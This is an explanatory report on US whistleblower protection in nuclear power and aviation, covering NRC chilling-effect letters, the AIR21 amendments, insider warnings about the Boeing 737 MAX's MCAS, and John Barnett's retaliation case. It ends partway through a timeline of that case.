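The guidance suggests measuring trust through behaviour as well as surveys. A company can compare the number of concerns that employees raise internally with the number they take to the NRC, and track how many are anonymous. If internal reports at a plant fall from 200 to 100 in a year while allegations to the NRC rise from 5 to 15, employees are probably losing faith in their managers. If both numbers fall by half, the comparison doesn't show whether trust has changed, and the NRC warns that no single indicator is enough.

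The NRC also told companies that its inspectors would not use the new guidance to assess them beyond what they already did. In 1999 the Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned the NRC to require one part of what the guidance now covers, training supervisors in employee protection. The NRC denied the petition in 2004, saying its existing regulations were adequate. Supervisors make many of the decisions that lead to retaliation claims, and training them is cheap and easy to verify, so the objection about subjectivity hardly applies to this proposal.

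### The chilling effect letter

When the NRC thinks workers at a site are afraid to speak, it can send the company a "chilling effect letter" to ask what the company is doing about it. The agency originally used these letters after finding that retaliation might have occurred. It has since used them more broadly, as in a letter to the University of Missouri about its research reactor.

The NRC cited the university in 1994 for retaliating against two employees. In 2000 its investigators looked into a claim that managers had retaliated against a senior research scientist. They did not substantiate the claim or find any violation of NRC rules, but they confirmed an anonymous allegation that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management for fear of retaliation. In its letter of 5 March, the NRC (2001) gave the university 60 days to reply under oath. The university had to assess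 whether employees felt free to report problems and whether the steps it had taken after 1994 were still working. The NRC suggested that people from outside the reactor carry out the assessment, asked the university to present the results at a public meeting, and published the letter.

The letter's main advantage is that the NRC can act when workers are afraid to speak up, without first proving retaliation. But the letter carries no fine, and it relies on publicity and the prospect of closer inspection. In a serious case, the NRC follows up the company's answer with inspections and confidential interviews. It closes the matter once it judges that the improvement is likely to last, a judgment that again depends on what workers will tell an official.

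### Davis-Besse

The commissioners rejected the binding rule while the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was shut because of one of the most serious failures in the American nuclear industry since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of its reactor vessel found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

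Many people had seen signs of the leak. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits streaming down the vessel head and recorded them in the plant's problem-reporting system. Rust particles had also been clogging filters inside the containment building, and workers had to replace them every few days rather than every few weeks. The owner, FirstEnergy, installed equipment to clean the air and kept the reactor running. NRC inspectors also knew about the filters but did not connect the clogging to a leak.

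Employees at Davis-Besse had reported the symptoms, but managers treated the symptoms as a nuisance to work around, so a lack of reporting channels was not the main problem. A company needs more than a concerns programme and an open-door policy, because employees soon learn whether a report leads to a repair.

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the system, said he had pressed for a full cleaning of the vessel head and that managers had cut the work short to keep to schedule. FirstEnergy dismissed him in 2002, and he claimed retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists took his side. The NRC disagreed and barred him from the industry for five years because he had recorded the head as clean, and in 2008 a federal jury convicted him of misleading the agency about the head's condition. An engineer who reports a problem and then signs papers that play it down may be both a whistleblower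 and a participant in the wrongdoing, and the law does not deal easily with people who are both.

The NRC was also at fault. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until February. The agency's Inspector General found that concern for FirstEnergy's finances had influenced the decision. Workers have less reason to risk calling the regulator if they suspect that it, too, puts the schedule first.

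FirstEnergy later paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and paid another $28 million under an agreement with the Justice Department. As a condition of the plant's restart in 2004, the NRC required yearly independent assessments for five years, covering safety culture and the work environment. In 2006 the agency also gave safety culture a larger place in routine inspections. Inspectors can now ask a plant with persistent problems to commission an independent assessment, so the NRC has gradually adopted part of what it declined to put into a rule.

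### Watts Bar

In March 2016 the NRC sent a chilling effect letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, about the operations department at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. NRC interviews had shown that the plant's control-room operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns, and that some thought managers were exerting too much influence on decisions in the control room. Operators must be able to stop a start-up when something looks wrong. A survey of the whole site could easily have missed the problem. If 60 operators at a plant with 1,000 employees were afraid to speak up and everyone else was content, about 94 per cent of employees would report that all was well.

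The letter came after an incident in November 2015, when operators starting up Unit 1 had trouble controlling the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling system. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 over the start-up and inaccurate information that TVA staff had given the agency about it. The letter had followed within months of the incident, while the proposed fine took five years, which is a fair measure of how much faster the milder tool can be.

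In 2020, the NRC proposed a separate fine of $606,942 against TVA after concluding that managers had retaliated against two former employees, one at its Sequoyah plant and the other at its corporate office, for raising concerns about a chilled work environment. TVA denied retaliation and challenged the fine before the NRC's licensing board, a panel of administrative judges. The agency has to prove to the board why a manager acted as he did, using documents and testimony that the company can contest. It can issue a chilling effect letter without having to defend it at such a hearing.

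### What the allegation figures can tell us

The NRC began publishing yearly reports on allegations as part of its response to the 1994 review. Baker and Gillespie's *Annual Report Status of Allegation Program* is an early one. The agency received several hundred allegations a year during the 2010s, and the number fell over the decade. Several reactors closed in those years, so the fall is poor evidence that workers had become more content or more afraid.

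Few retaliation claims end in a finding against the company. Members of the public told the NRC's task group that investigators substantiated about 10 per cent of them or less, and the task group's leader repeated the figure at the 2002 briefing. The low rate could mean that most claims are unfounded, or that the NRC rarely manages to prove a motive. If 40 out of 100 claims were true and the NRC confirmed 10, it would have missed three-quarters of the real cases, but the rate would be the same as if only 10 had been true. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how common retaliation is, though it may well discourage a worker who is deciding whether to report.

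Some insiders doubt that companies change without pressure. Nancy Kymn Harvin ran organisational development at the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. She said their owner, PSEG, fired her in March 2003 for demanding action on employees' safety concerns. She later told the trade magazine ISHN that the company seemed to do the right thing only under significant external pressure (*More safety culture problems in nuke industry*). The history of Millstone, where dissent was unwelcome for years until the reactors could not run, supports her view.

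### The NRC since 2025

A regulator needs experienced staff to apply this kind of outside pressure, and the NRC is losing them. Executive Order 14300, which led the agency to rewrite its regulations, also required it to reorganise and adjust its staffing, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. More staff than normal have been leaving, and the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them.

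Neither account mentions the staff who handle allegations, so the effect on their work can only be inferred. Keeping the 1996 statement and the 2005 guidance in force takes almost no NRC resources, but interviewing a control-room crew in confidence or judging whether a company's reassuring survey is believable takes time and experience. No rule requires the NRC to assess each plant's work environment in this way, so it could do much less of this work without changing its regulations.

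## How does aviation law protect workers, and whom did it leave out?

Congress passed AIR21 in April 2000, twenty-two years after it first protected nuclear workers, and wrote it with airlines in mind. For its first twenty years, the law did not clearly cover the engineers and inspectors who design and build aircraft.

### The gap in the original text

The early version of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49* (2001), forbade retaliation by any "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier". An air carrier is roughly an airline, and "contractor" meant a company that performed safety-sensitive functions for one. The law therefore protected an airline's own mechanics and mechanics at outside repair shops that worked for it.

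An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer was in a weaker position, because selling aircraft to airlines is not obviously performing a safety function for them. She could still argue that she was covered by pointing to a case, cited by OSHA, in which a parts maker counted as a contractor to the airlines that bought its parts because the FAA regulated it extensively and the airlines' safety depended on its compliance. The Boeing whistleblower John Barnett was also able to start a case under the old wording. He was seven years into it when he took his own life in 2024, according to *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* (Schweller, 2025).

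Workers further from an airline had a harder time arguing that the law covered them. An engineer at a small firm that made sensors for a manufacturer's new model, for example, would have had to persuade a judge that the manufacturer was a contractor to an airline and that her employer was the manufacturer's subcontractor. Her employer could contest both points before anyone considered why she had lost her job.

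The gap was especially worrying because Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate the certification of new designs to manufacturers' own employees and consultants (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). These people are well placed to see faults in the designs they check for the agency, but the manufacturer pays them and can easily punish them for reporting a fault.

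At a public meeting in October 2019, OSHA still described AIR21 as a law for air carriers and their contractors and subcontractors. Three people spoke from the floor, two from mechanics' unions and one a lawyer for airline workers. Boeing sent two representatives, but the minutes (OSHA, 2019) record no remarks from either.

### What the 2020 Act changed

The U.S. *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act*, which became law on 27 December 2020, extended AIR21 beyond airlines to companies that hold FAA certificates for designing or producing aircraft, and to suppliers. "Contractor" now includes anyone who does safety-sensitive work on the design or production of an aircraft, engine, propeller or component for a certificate holder, so the engineer at the sensor firm no longer needs to connect her employer to an airline.

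It is still uncertain whether the law covers some companies. No statute, regulation or court decision has defined "supplier", so OSHA's investigators start from the dictionary definition. OSHA believes the law covers subcontractors only if they perform safety-sensitive functions, but its guide sets no such condition for suppliers. A firm that sells office chairs to an aircraft manufacturer is a supplier in the ordinary sense, though Congress probably did not have such firms in mind. There is also no public list of companies that hold design and production certificates, so OSHA may have to ask the FAA whether the law covers an employer.

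Workers abroad may still have no protection. A foreign company can be a contractor under AIR21, but an employee's case must have a sufficient connection to the United States. A Chinese national working in China for an American company's subsidiary lost his job after raising concerns about a local subcontractor that made aircraft parts. An administrative law judge found the connection too weak, even though American airlines allegedly used the parts.

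This limit matters more as airlines send maintenance overseas. At the 2019 meeting, Gary Schaible, whose union local represented nearly 5,000 mechanics, said he had seen large-scale fraud by a vendor in China. He added that many countries doing this work had no equivalent of AIR21. Union leaders have an interest in keeping maintenance jobs at home, but the judge's decision shows that the gap exists.

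### Reports and refusals

AIR21 protects an employee who reports to a manager, an FAA inspector, or a hotline run by the FAA or the Transportation Security Administration. It also protects her if she is about to report and her employer knows it. The statute mentions information given to the employer or the federal government, but not to the press, so a mechanic who goes only to a newspaper takes a bigger risk.

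Workers typically report falsified records, poor repairs, or instructions not to write up a defect. Lee Seham, the lawyer at the 2019 meeting, described a mechanic who had asked his supervisor what to do when he saw damage. Under questioning, the supervisor admitted he had told the mechanic to report it if he wanted to keep his licence, but that he did not know what to tell him if he wanted to keep his job.

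Section 211, the nuclear statute, expressly protects refusals to work, but AIR21 does not mention them. Aviation workers who refuse a task depend on the Department of Labor's reading of the law, which the department has described in different ways. According to *Whistleblowers Air Carriers* (2013), an employee could refuse to work if she reasonably believed her working conditions were unsafe or unhealthful and no responsible official had adequately explained why they were safe. Under the current test, she must reasonably believe that the task would make her violate aviation safety rules. This test is better suited to dangers to passengers, but it does not cover refusing a task that is dangerous but legal.

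Pilots have the clearest right to refuse, because FAA regulations make the pilot in command responsible for deciding whether an aircraft is safe to fly. In one case OSHA cites, a pilot heard from a crew member that his aircraft had flown through severe turbulence earlier that day. He noted this in the logbook and refused to fly until the airline did the mandatory inspection. AIR21 protected him because his belief was reasonable.

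Like the nuclear rules, AIR21 does not protect an employee who deliberately breaks a safety rule on her own initiative. It can still protect a mechanic who skips an inspection on a supervisor's orders and later reports it, because the exclusion does not apply to someone acting at the employer's express or implied direction.

### From the complaint to the appeals court

An aviation employee has 90 days to complain to OSHA, half the time a nuclear worker gets. Under the current text of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the period starts when the violation occurs, but OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* counts from when the employee learns of the employer's action. It is safer to use the earlier date.

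OSHA first checks whether a worker's complaint, with anything she adds in an interview, describes a plausible case of retaliation. The employer can stop the investigation at this stage if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without her report. Otherwise, the statute gives OSHA 60 days to investigate.

If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order. The employer has 30 days to object and request a hearing. An objection suspends every part of the order except reinstatement. This exception may be the most valuable part of AIR21 for someone without savings, because the employee can return to work and earn a wage while the employer contests the case.

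It is less certain that anyone can force a company to obey a preliminary order to reinstate an employee. The statute's enforcement provisions refer to final orders, and the department issues preliminary orders under a different paragraph. A company that refuses to take the employee back can therefore argue that no court may compel it to do so until the case is over.

If neither side objects within 30 days, OSHA's findings become final and no court can review them. If either side objects, an administrative law judge in the Department of Labor hears the case from the beginning. Both sides can demand documents and present witnesses. OSHA does not usually take part, and its file does not automatically become evidence, so an employee who won at OSHA must prove her case again.

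The losing side can then ask the department's Administrative Review Board to take the case, though the board may decline. The Secretary of Labor can review the board's decision. After the final order, the losing side has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

The statute allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 for objections and 120 for a final order after the hearing, or 210 days plus the hearing. Seham, who had represented employees in 50 AIR21 cases against ten airlines, said his firm had seen several two-year delays and that judges typically told the parties at the end of a trial that a decision would take another year. He also complained that investigators sometimes deferred to arbitration under a union contract, in one case after holding the complaint for seven months. Seham speaks for one side and his account dates from 2019, but even half the delay he described would far exceed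 the statutory limits.

### Two agencies, two questions

The FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program* explains that the agency investigates only the alleged safety violation, while OSHA investigates and rules on the retaliation. AIR21 does not make either agency's finding binding on the other.

Suppose a mechanic reports that a repair crew used the wrong rivets, and the airline fires her the next day. The FAA inspects the aircraft and finds that the rules allow those rivets. She can still win her retaliation complaint at OSHA if a mechanic with her training could reasonably have thought they were wrong. She could also lose that complaint even if the FAA confirms the fault and requires the airline to fix it, because OSHA might accept that the airline would have laid her off anyway.

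This separation is important because the FAA confirms few reports. Schweller cites a *Seattle Times* analysis in which more than 90 per cent of safety complaints from 2020 through 2023 ended with no violation found. If a retaliation claim required the FAA's agreement, few employees would have one. The FAA's conclusion can still serve as evidence before OSHA, since an employer will find it hard to call an employee's belief unreasonable once the FAA has confirmed the violation.

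Under the nuclear statute, a finding that a worker did not suffer retaliation cannot count against the worker's safety report. AIR21 has no such rule, so an FAA inspector who learns that OSHA has rejected a retaliation complaint could wrongly take the safety report less seriously.

### What the 2024 Act changed

Schaible told OSHA in 2019 that the FAA should treat retaliation as a violation in itself. Congress moved in that direction with the FAA Reauthorization Act (*Public Law 118–63*, 2024). If a company disobeys a final order, the Secretary of Labor and the FAA administrator must now consult on what to do. The Secretary can still sue to enforce the order, and the FAA can impose a fine.

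The Act also added AIR21 to the list of provisions for which the FAA itself can impose civil penalties. This power does not depend on a company having disobeyed an order, so it appears to let the FAA fine a company for the retaliation itself. NT Lakis, a law firm with an affiliated employers' association, puts the maximum at $1.2 million. But the FAA will probably wait for OSHA's findings before imposing a fine, in which case a long delay at OSHA would postpone both the penalty and the employee's remedy.

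The Act also requires outside review of the FAA's own whistleblower office, the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations. According to the House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Section-by-Section Summary FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2024), the office will undergo a peer review every five years, similar to those for federal inspectors general. The Department of Transportation's inspector general must then tell Congress what is being done about the results. A review could reveal that the office closes cases too quickly, but a whistleblower cannot use it to appeal the handling of her own report.

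The Act requires recurrent training for manufacturers' employees who do delegated certification work, including training on how to report safety concerns. Congress did not add a financial reward for whistleblowers, as exists in car safety, where the regulator paid $24 million in 2021 to a whistleblower who reported engine defects at Hyundai and Kia.

### Should employees be able to go to federal court?

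The 2024 Act also does not let aviation workers take their cases to a federal district court if the Department of Labor is slow to decide them. Nuclear workers can do this after a year, and workers using Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud statute that Trevor Murray used against UBS, can do it after 180 days. An inspector who reports unsafe bolts therefore cannot put his case before a jury, although a bank analyst who reports pressure to slant his research can. There seems to be no safety reason for this difference.

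This option differs from an ordinary appeal, which AIR21 whistleblowers do have. Once the department has issued its final order, they can appeal to a federal appeals court, which reviews the decision on the existing record and does not hear the witnesses again. A district court would hear the whole case itself. Some advocates confuse the two. Schweller, for example, writes that AIR21 whistleblowers have no right to appeal decisions before a federal court.

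An employee whose complaint has spent two years at OSHA cannot appeal, because there is no final order to appeal. AIR21 lets her ask a district court to make the Department of Labor carry out a mandatory duty, but the court will not decide whether her employer retaliated.

Employers already consider AIR21 claims easy to bring. Seyfarth's *Transportation Law* (2026), an advertisement by a law firm that defends airlines, attributes the growth in litigation partly to "the ease in bringing an AIR21 claim". An employee can complain by telephone, in any language, and have OSHA investigate at public expense. If her complaint is frivolous, the Labor Department can award the employer no more than $1,000 in legal fees. If employees could also take their claims to federal court, an employer might have to pay for a year of proceedings at the department and then start again in court. Employers can also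 point out that the department's hearings are thorough, since one that Seyfarth describes lasted three weeks and involved dozens of witnesses.

However, an easy way to file a complaint does not help much if nobody decides it. The stronger objection to letting employees sue in federal court is that many could not afford to. Seham, who represents them, told OSHA that many lacked the resources and needed an OSHA decision first to make a lawsuit feasible. Faster investigations would probably help these employees more, but Congress could provide both. A right to sue that begins only after the department misses its deadline would not burden employers in cases decided on time.

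## What did insiders report about the 737 MAX before it crashed?

Congress extended AIR21 to manufacturers' employees after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Well before the first crash, people at Boeing had questioned the aircraft's design and the conditions in which the company was building it. Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from two congressional reports, the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

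Democratic staff wrote both reports, and Republicans on the House committee called the House report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements therefore deserve some caution, but it draws heavily on time-stamped company emails, which are better evidence of what people knew at the time than what they said afterwards.

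### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail. It acted without any command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed.

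The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the fuselage to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. On 29 October a new crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed six minutes after take-off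 and killed all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. About 1,500 of them served as "authorised representatives", who decided on the FAA's behalf whether a design met its rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including those that concerned MCAS.

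Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. An older system had the same weakness, but under it the FAA appointed each engineer individually and gave him a regular contact at the agency. Under the system the FAA introduced from 2005, Boeing chose the representatives, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This spared the FAA many enquiries, but a representative who disagreed with his managers about a design had no easy way to ask the agency what it thought.

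Richard Kucera described this kind of pressure at the engine maker GE Aviation to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said he inspected a new engine for the FAA and found 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve. In 2021, he said, his supervisor threatened to fire him for putting the schedule at risk. GE then gave him a "coaching plan", which he believed made him responsible for the condition of the engines he was supposed to inspect impartially.

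Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. People with a grievance may have been keener to respond, or more afraid to, so the true share could be higher or lower. Even a much smaller share would have been worrying, because these employees were supposed to act independently of Boeing.

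In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 Boeing staff about the same question, and 35 per cent of respondents raised concerns about undue influence. If the respondents were those 32 people, that is about 11 of them, too few to tell whether the pressure had eased since 2016. The FAA planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 representatives then at Boeing.

### Questions about MCAS, 2012 to 2016

The earliest sign of danger came in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond after MCAS activated wrongly. He judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four representatives knew of it, but the House investigators found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing told the FAA. Boeing replied that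 no rule required it to share the documents.

Boeing also had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative approved the plan. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the meeting record, the name was to be used only inside the company.

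In December 2015 a representative emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Such a failure later triggered MCAS in both crashes, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. The question does not seem to have reached Teal, who approved a redesign of MCAS three months later and told investigators that he had not known then about the single sensor.

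That redesign, on 30 March 2016, gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew because they had taken part in the flight tests, but they did not tell their colleagues. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

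In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble keeping a 737 MAX in trim, meaning balanced in level flight, because MCAS kept working against him. A representative asked whether airline pilots could cope with repeated activation and what would happen if the sensor gave false readings. His colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted his concerns. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and the representative did not tell the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews later faced almost exactly this situation.

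In August 2017, after airlines had begun flying the aircraft, Boeing found a related fault: an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. A representative accepted Boeing's plan to leave the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

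### Curtis Ewbank's rejected safety features

Curtis Ewbank was a Boeing engineer who worked on how pilots receive and respond to warnings. He and other specialists recommended fitting the MAX with "synthetic airspeed", a system that calculates the aircraft's speed and checks it against the measured speed. Boeing had already put it on the 787. A Boeing engineer raised the idea for the MAX in a February 2013 email, and House investigators found that managers rejected it because of its cost and the risk that it would lead to simulator training.

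Ewbank also supported a new warning for pilots whose aircraft was rolling too far to one side. In a Boeing study with 30 airline pilots, the warning helped them keep track of the aircraft's position. He said he had trouble getting it approved for the MAX because it affected training.

In 2014, European regulators asked Boeing whether it knew of other cases where the 737's automatic throttle had disconnected during landing and the crew had not responded properly. Ewbank and a colleague found five that might be relevant. By his account, his managers decided to fix the problem themselves rather than tell the regulators. He left Boeing in 2015 in protest at how managers had justified the MAX's design. He recalled one manager saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." He later returned to the company.

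### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton, Washington factory where Boeing built the MAX, was worried about how workers were assembling it. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 programme, to ask for a meeting. He wrote that pressure to meet the schedule was damaging quality and safety, and that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane".

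Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would have temporarily halted production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The email survives, but the account of Campbell's reply comes from Pierson's testimony. Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired employees to help. Pierson retired that year, and the Lion Air aircraft crashed about three months after the meeting.

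### FAA specialists whom managers overruled

Some FAA engineers also had concerns about the MAX. Michael Collins, who worked at the agency for 29 years, told the Senate Commerce Committee that at least 13 engineers, a pilot and four managers had objected to how the FAA assessed the aircraft's rudder controls. Senior managers sided with Boeing. Collins said the FAA had also approved a fuel pump against an engineer's advice about its electrical protection.

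Collins's most persuasive example concerned the Boeing 787. An FAA specialist wanted a steel enclosure around its lithium-ion battery, with a vent to the outside, in case of fire. Managers overruled him and left the battery's approval to Boeing. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the 787. It let the aircraft fly again with a vented steel enclosure around the battery. Ali Bahrami, who was in charge of the 787's certification, said the FAA had known about the hazards and had done its best with the knowledge available, but Collins's account suggests that this knowledge included the better solution.

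The FAA surveyed all 7,147 employees of its safety organisation in late 2019 and early 2020, and 1,814 replied. Among respondents, 69 per cent felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, but about half believed that such concerns would go unaddressed.

### What people said after the crashes

Ewbank began writing an ethics complaint after the Lion Air crash and submitted it to Boeing on 29 April 2019, seven weeks after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. In it he called the failure to check the sensor data that drove MCAS "unconscionable". He had worked on related problems before 2015, but Boeing received this explicit criticism of MCAS too late to use it to prevent either crash.

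The FAA had already certified the aircraft when Joe Jacobsen, an FAA engineer who had worked at Boeing, learned that MCAS relied on a single sensor. He told three managers that this was a serious design flaw. He believed six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted it if anyone had briefed them. His estimate is plausible, but he made it after he knew what had gone wrong.

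Pierson later pointed to 13 other safety incidents on new MAX aircraft, 11 of them in the five months between the crashes. He calculated that, at the same rate, 42 more would have occurred by December 2020 if the aircraft had kept flying. It is hard to judge how abnormal that rate was without the rate for other new airliners.

Boeing and the FAA both said the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules were flawed. Flying's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing* reported that, after the Senate report, Boeing said it encouraged employees to speak up and protected them from retaliation, and the FAA said it took all whistleblower allegations seriously. Neither Boeing nor the FAA addressed the specific allegations in these statements.

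### Which warnings could have prevented the crashes?

The questions asked in December 2015 and June 2016 directly concerned what later caused the crashes. Boeing could have made MCAS compare the two sensors and stay off when they disagreed, or limited how often it could activate. The 2012 test result was nearly as important, because it gave Boeing a reason to tell pilots about MCAS and train them to stop it. The Lion Air crew who landed safely had someone with them who knew which switches would stop it.

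Synthetic airspeed might also have helped. Ewbank explained that the checks behind it also detect false angle-of-attack readings and keep other systems from using them. But Boeing would have had to connect MCAS to those checks. Ewbank wrote that, even without synthetic airspeed, it was unacceptable for such a system to rely on a single sensor without checking its data. A working alert would have shown pilots that the sensors disagreed but would not have stopped MCAS.

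Most of the other warnings had no direct connection with MCAS. They concerned the roll warning, the automatic throttle, the rudder and the fuel pump. Pierson's case is less clear. He thought that conditions at Renton could have led to electrical faults, and the Lion Air aircraft had shown problems on earlier flights. But the sensor that gave MCAS false readings did not come from his factory. A Florida repair firm had rebuilt it, and a mechanic in Indonesia had installed it the day before the crash. If Boeing had stopped the production line as Pierson wanted, it might have built the aircraft more carefully, but with the same MCAS.

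Stronger protection from retaliation might not have brought the crucial questions to the FAA. The engineers raised them with colleagues, who explained them away, and no rule required anyone to pass them on. Even if the questions had reached the agency, its managers might have sided with Boeing, as they did over the rudder. But a representative with his own contact at the FAA could at least have asked a specialist whether one sensor was enough.

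## How were Boeing's whistleblowers treated, up to and after the 2024 hearings?

John Barnett took his concerns about Boeing's 787 to his managers, the company's ethics office, the FAA and OSHA. The FAA upheld one of those concerns within about two months. When he died seven years later, his case was still open and no judge had decided whether Boeing had punished him for raising them.

### What Barnett reported

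Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and became a quality manager at its 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, in November 2010. His *First Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers filed with the Department of Labor in 2021, gives his side of the story. In 2014 he found that fasteners in the floor were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring and electrical boxes. A manager told him to leave them there because removing the ceiling panels to clean up would cost too much. He later reported that emergency oxygen bottles were failing to discharge and that defective parts had disappeared. He also objected to a scheme that let mechanics approve their own work.

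In June 2014 Barnett complained to the ethics office about a manager who, he said, ignored violations. By his account the office upheld the complaint but nothing changed, and a month later the manager cut his performance score to 15, when 18 counted as satisfactory. The review criticised him for using email "to express process violations" rather than talking to people face to face. That wording comes from a Boeing document, so it is stronger evidence than Barnett's memory of what managers told him. If a quality manager raises problems only in conversation, there is no record for an FAA inspector to find or for the manager to use in a retaliation case.

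Barnett said managers also took him off investigations and blocked his transfer to other jobs at Boeing. In October 2016 he asked for someone outside South Carolina to look into this. The company gave the complaint to local human resources staff, and in January 2017 it told him his blacklisting claim was unsubstantiated. Days later he heard of an email that listed him among 49 "Quality Managers to get rid of".

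He complained to the FAA on 19 January 2017. The agency interviewed staff and checked records, and by 21 March it had concluded that Boeing had lost 53 defective parts because employees had not followed approved procedures, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). Boeing still had 176 records to check. The danger was that somebody might fit a lost part to an aircraft. The BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system* reported Boeing's reply that it had since "fully resolved" the FAA's findings.

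The evidence on the oxygen bottles is less clear. Barnett said that 75 of 300 had failed a test, and he concluded in his pleading that a quarter of the bottles on 787s in service would fail too. A test of 300 bottles at one factory cannot support that conclusion without more information about where they came from. According to The Independent, Boeing said it had identified some faulty bottles in 2017 and removed them, and the FAA said Boeing was dealing with the issue.

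Later evidence supports his objection to mechanics approving their own work. In 2021 the FAA told Boeing that it had wrongly given inspection authority to manufacturing staff without the right training. A Boeing vice-president later told accident investigators that the company was reversing much of its programme to remove inspections.

### Seven years without a ruling

Barnett filed his retaliation complaint with OSHA three days before he complained to the FAA. The dates below come mainly from *Troubled by Death of Boeing Whistleblower, KKC Compiles Case’s Legal Docket* (2024), which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm for whistleblowers, published after his death.

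| Date | Step in the retaliation case |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2017 | Barnett complains to OSHA under AIR21 |
| 1 March 2017 | He takes early retirement, which he blames on stress at work |
| November 2020 | OSHA finds no reasonable cause to believe that Boeing broke the law |
| February 2021 | The case goes to an administrative law judge |
| April 2022 | The case is reassigned |
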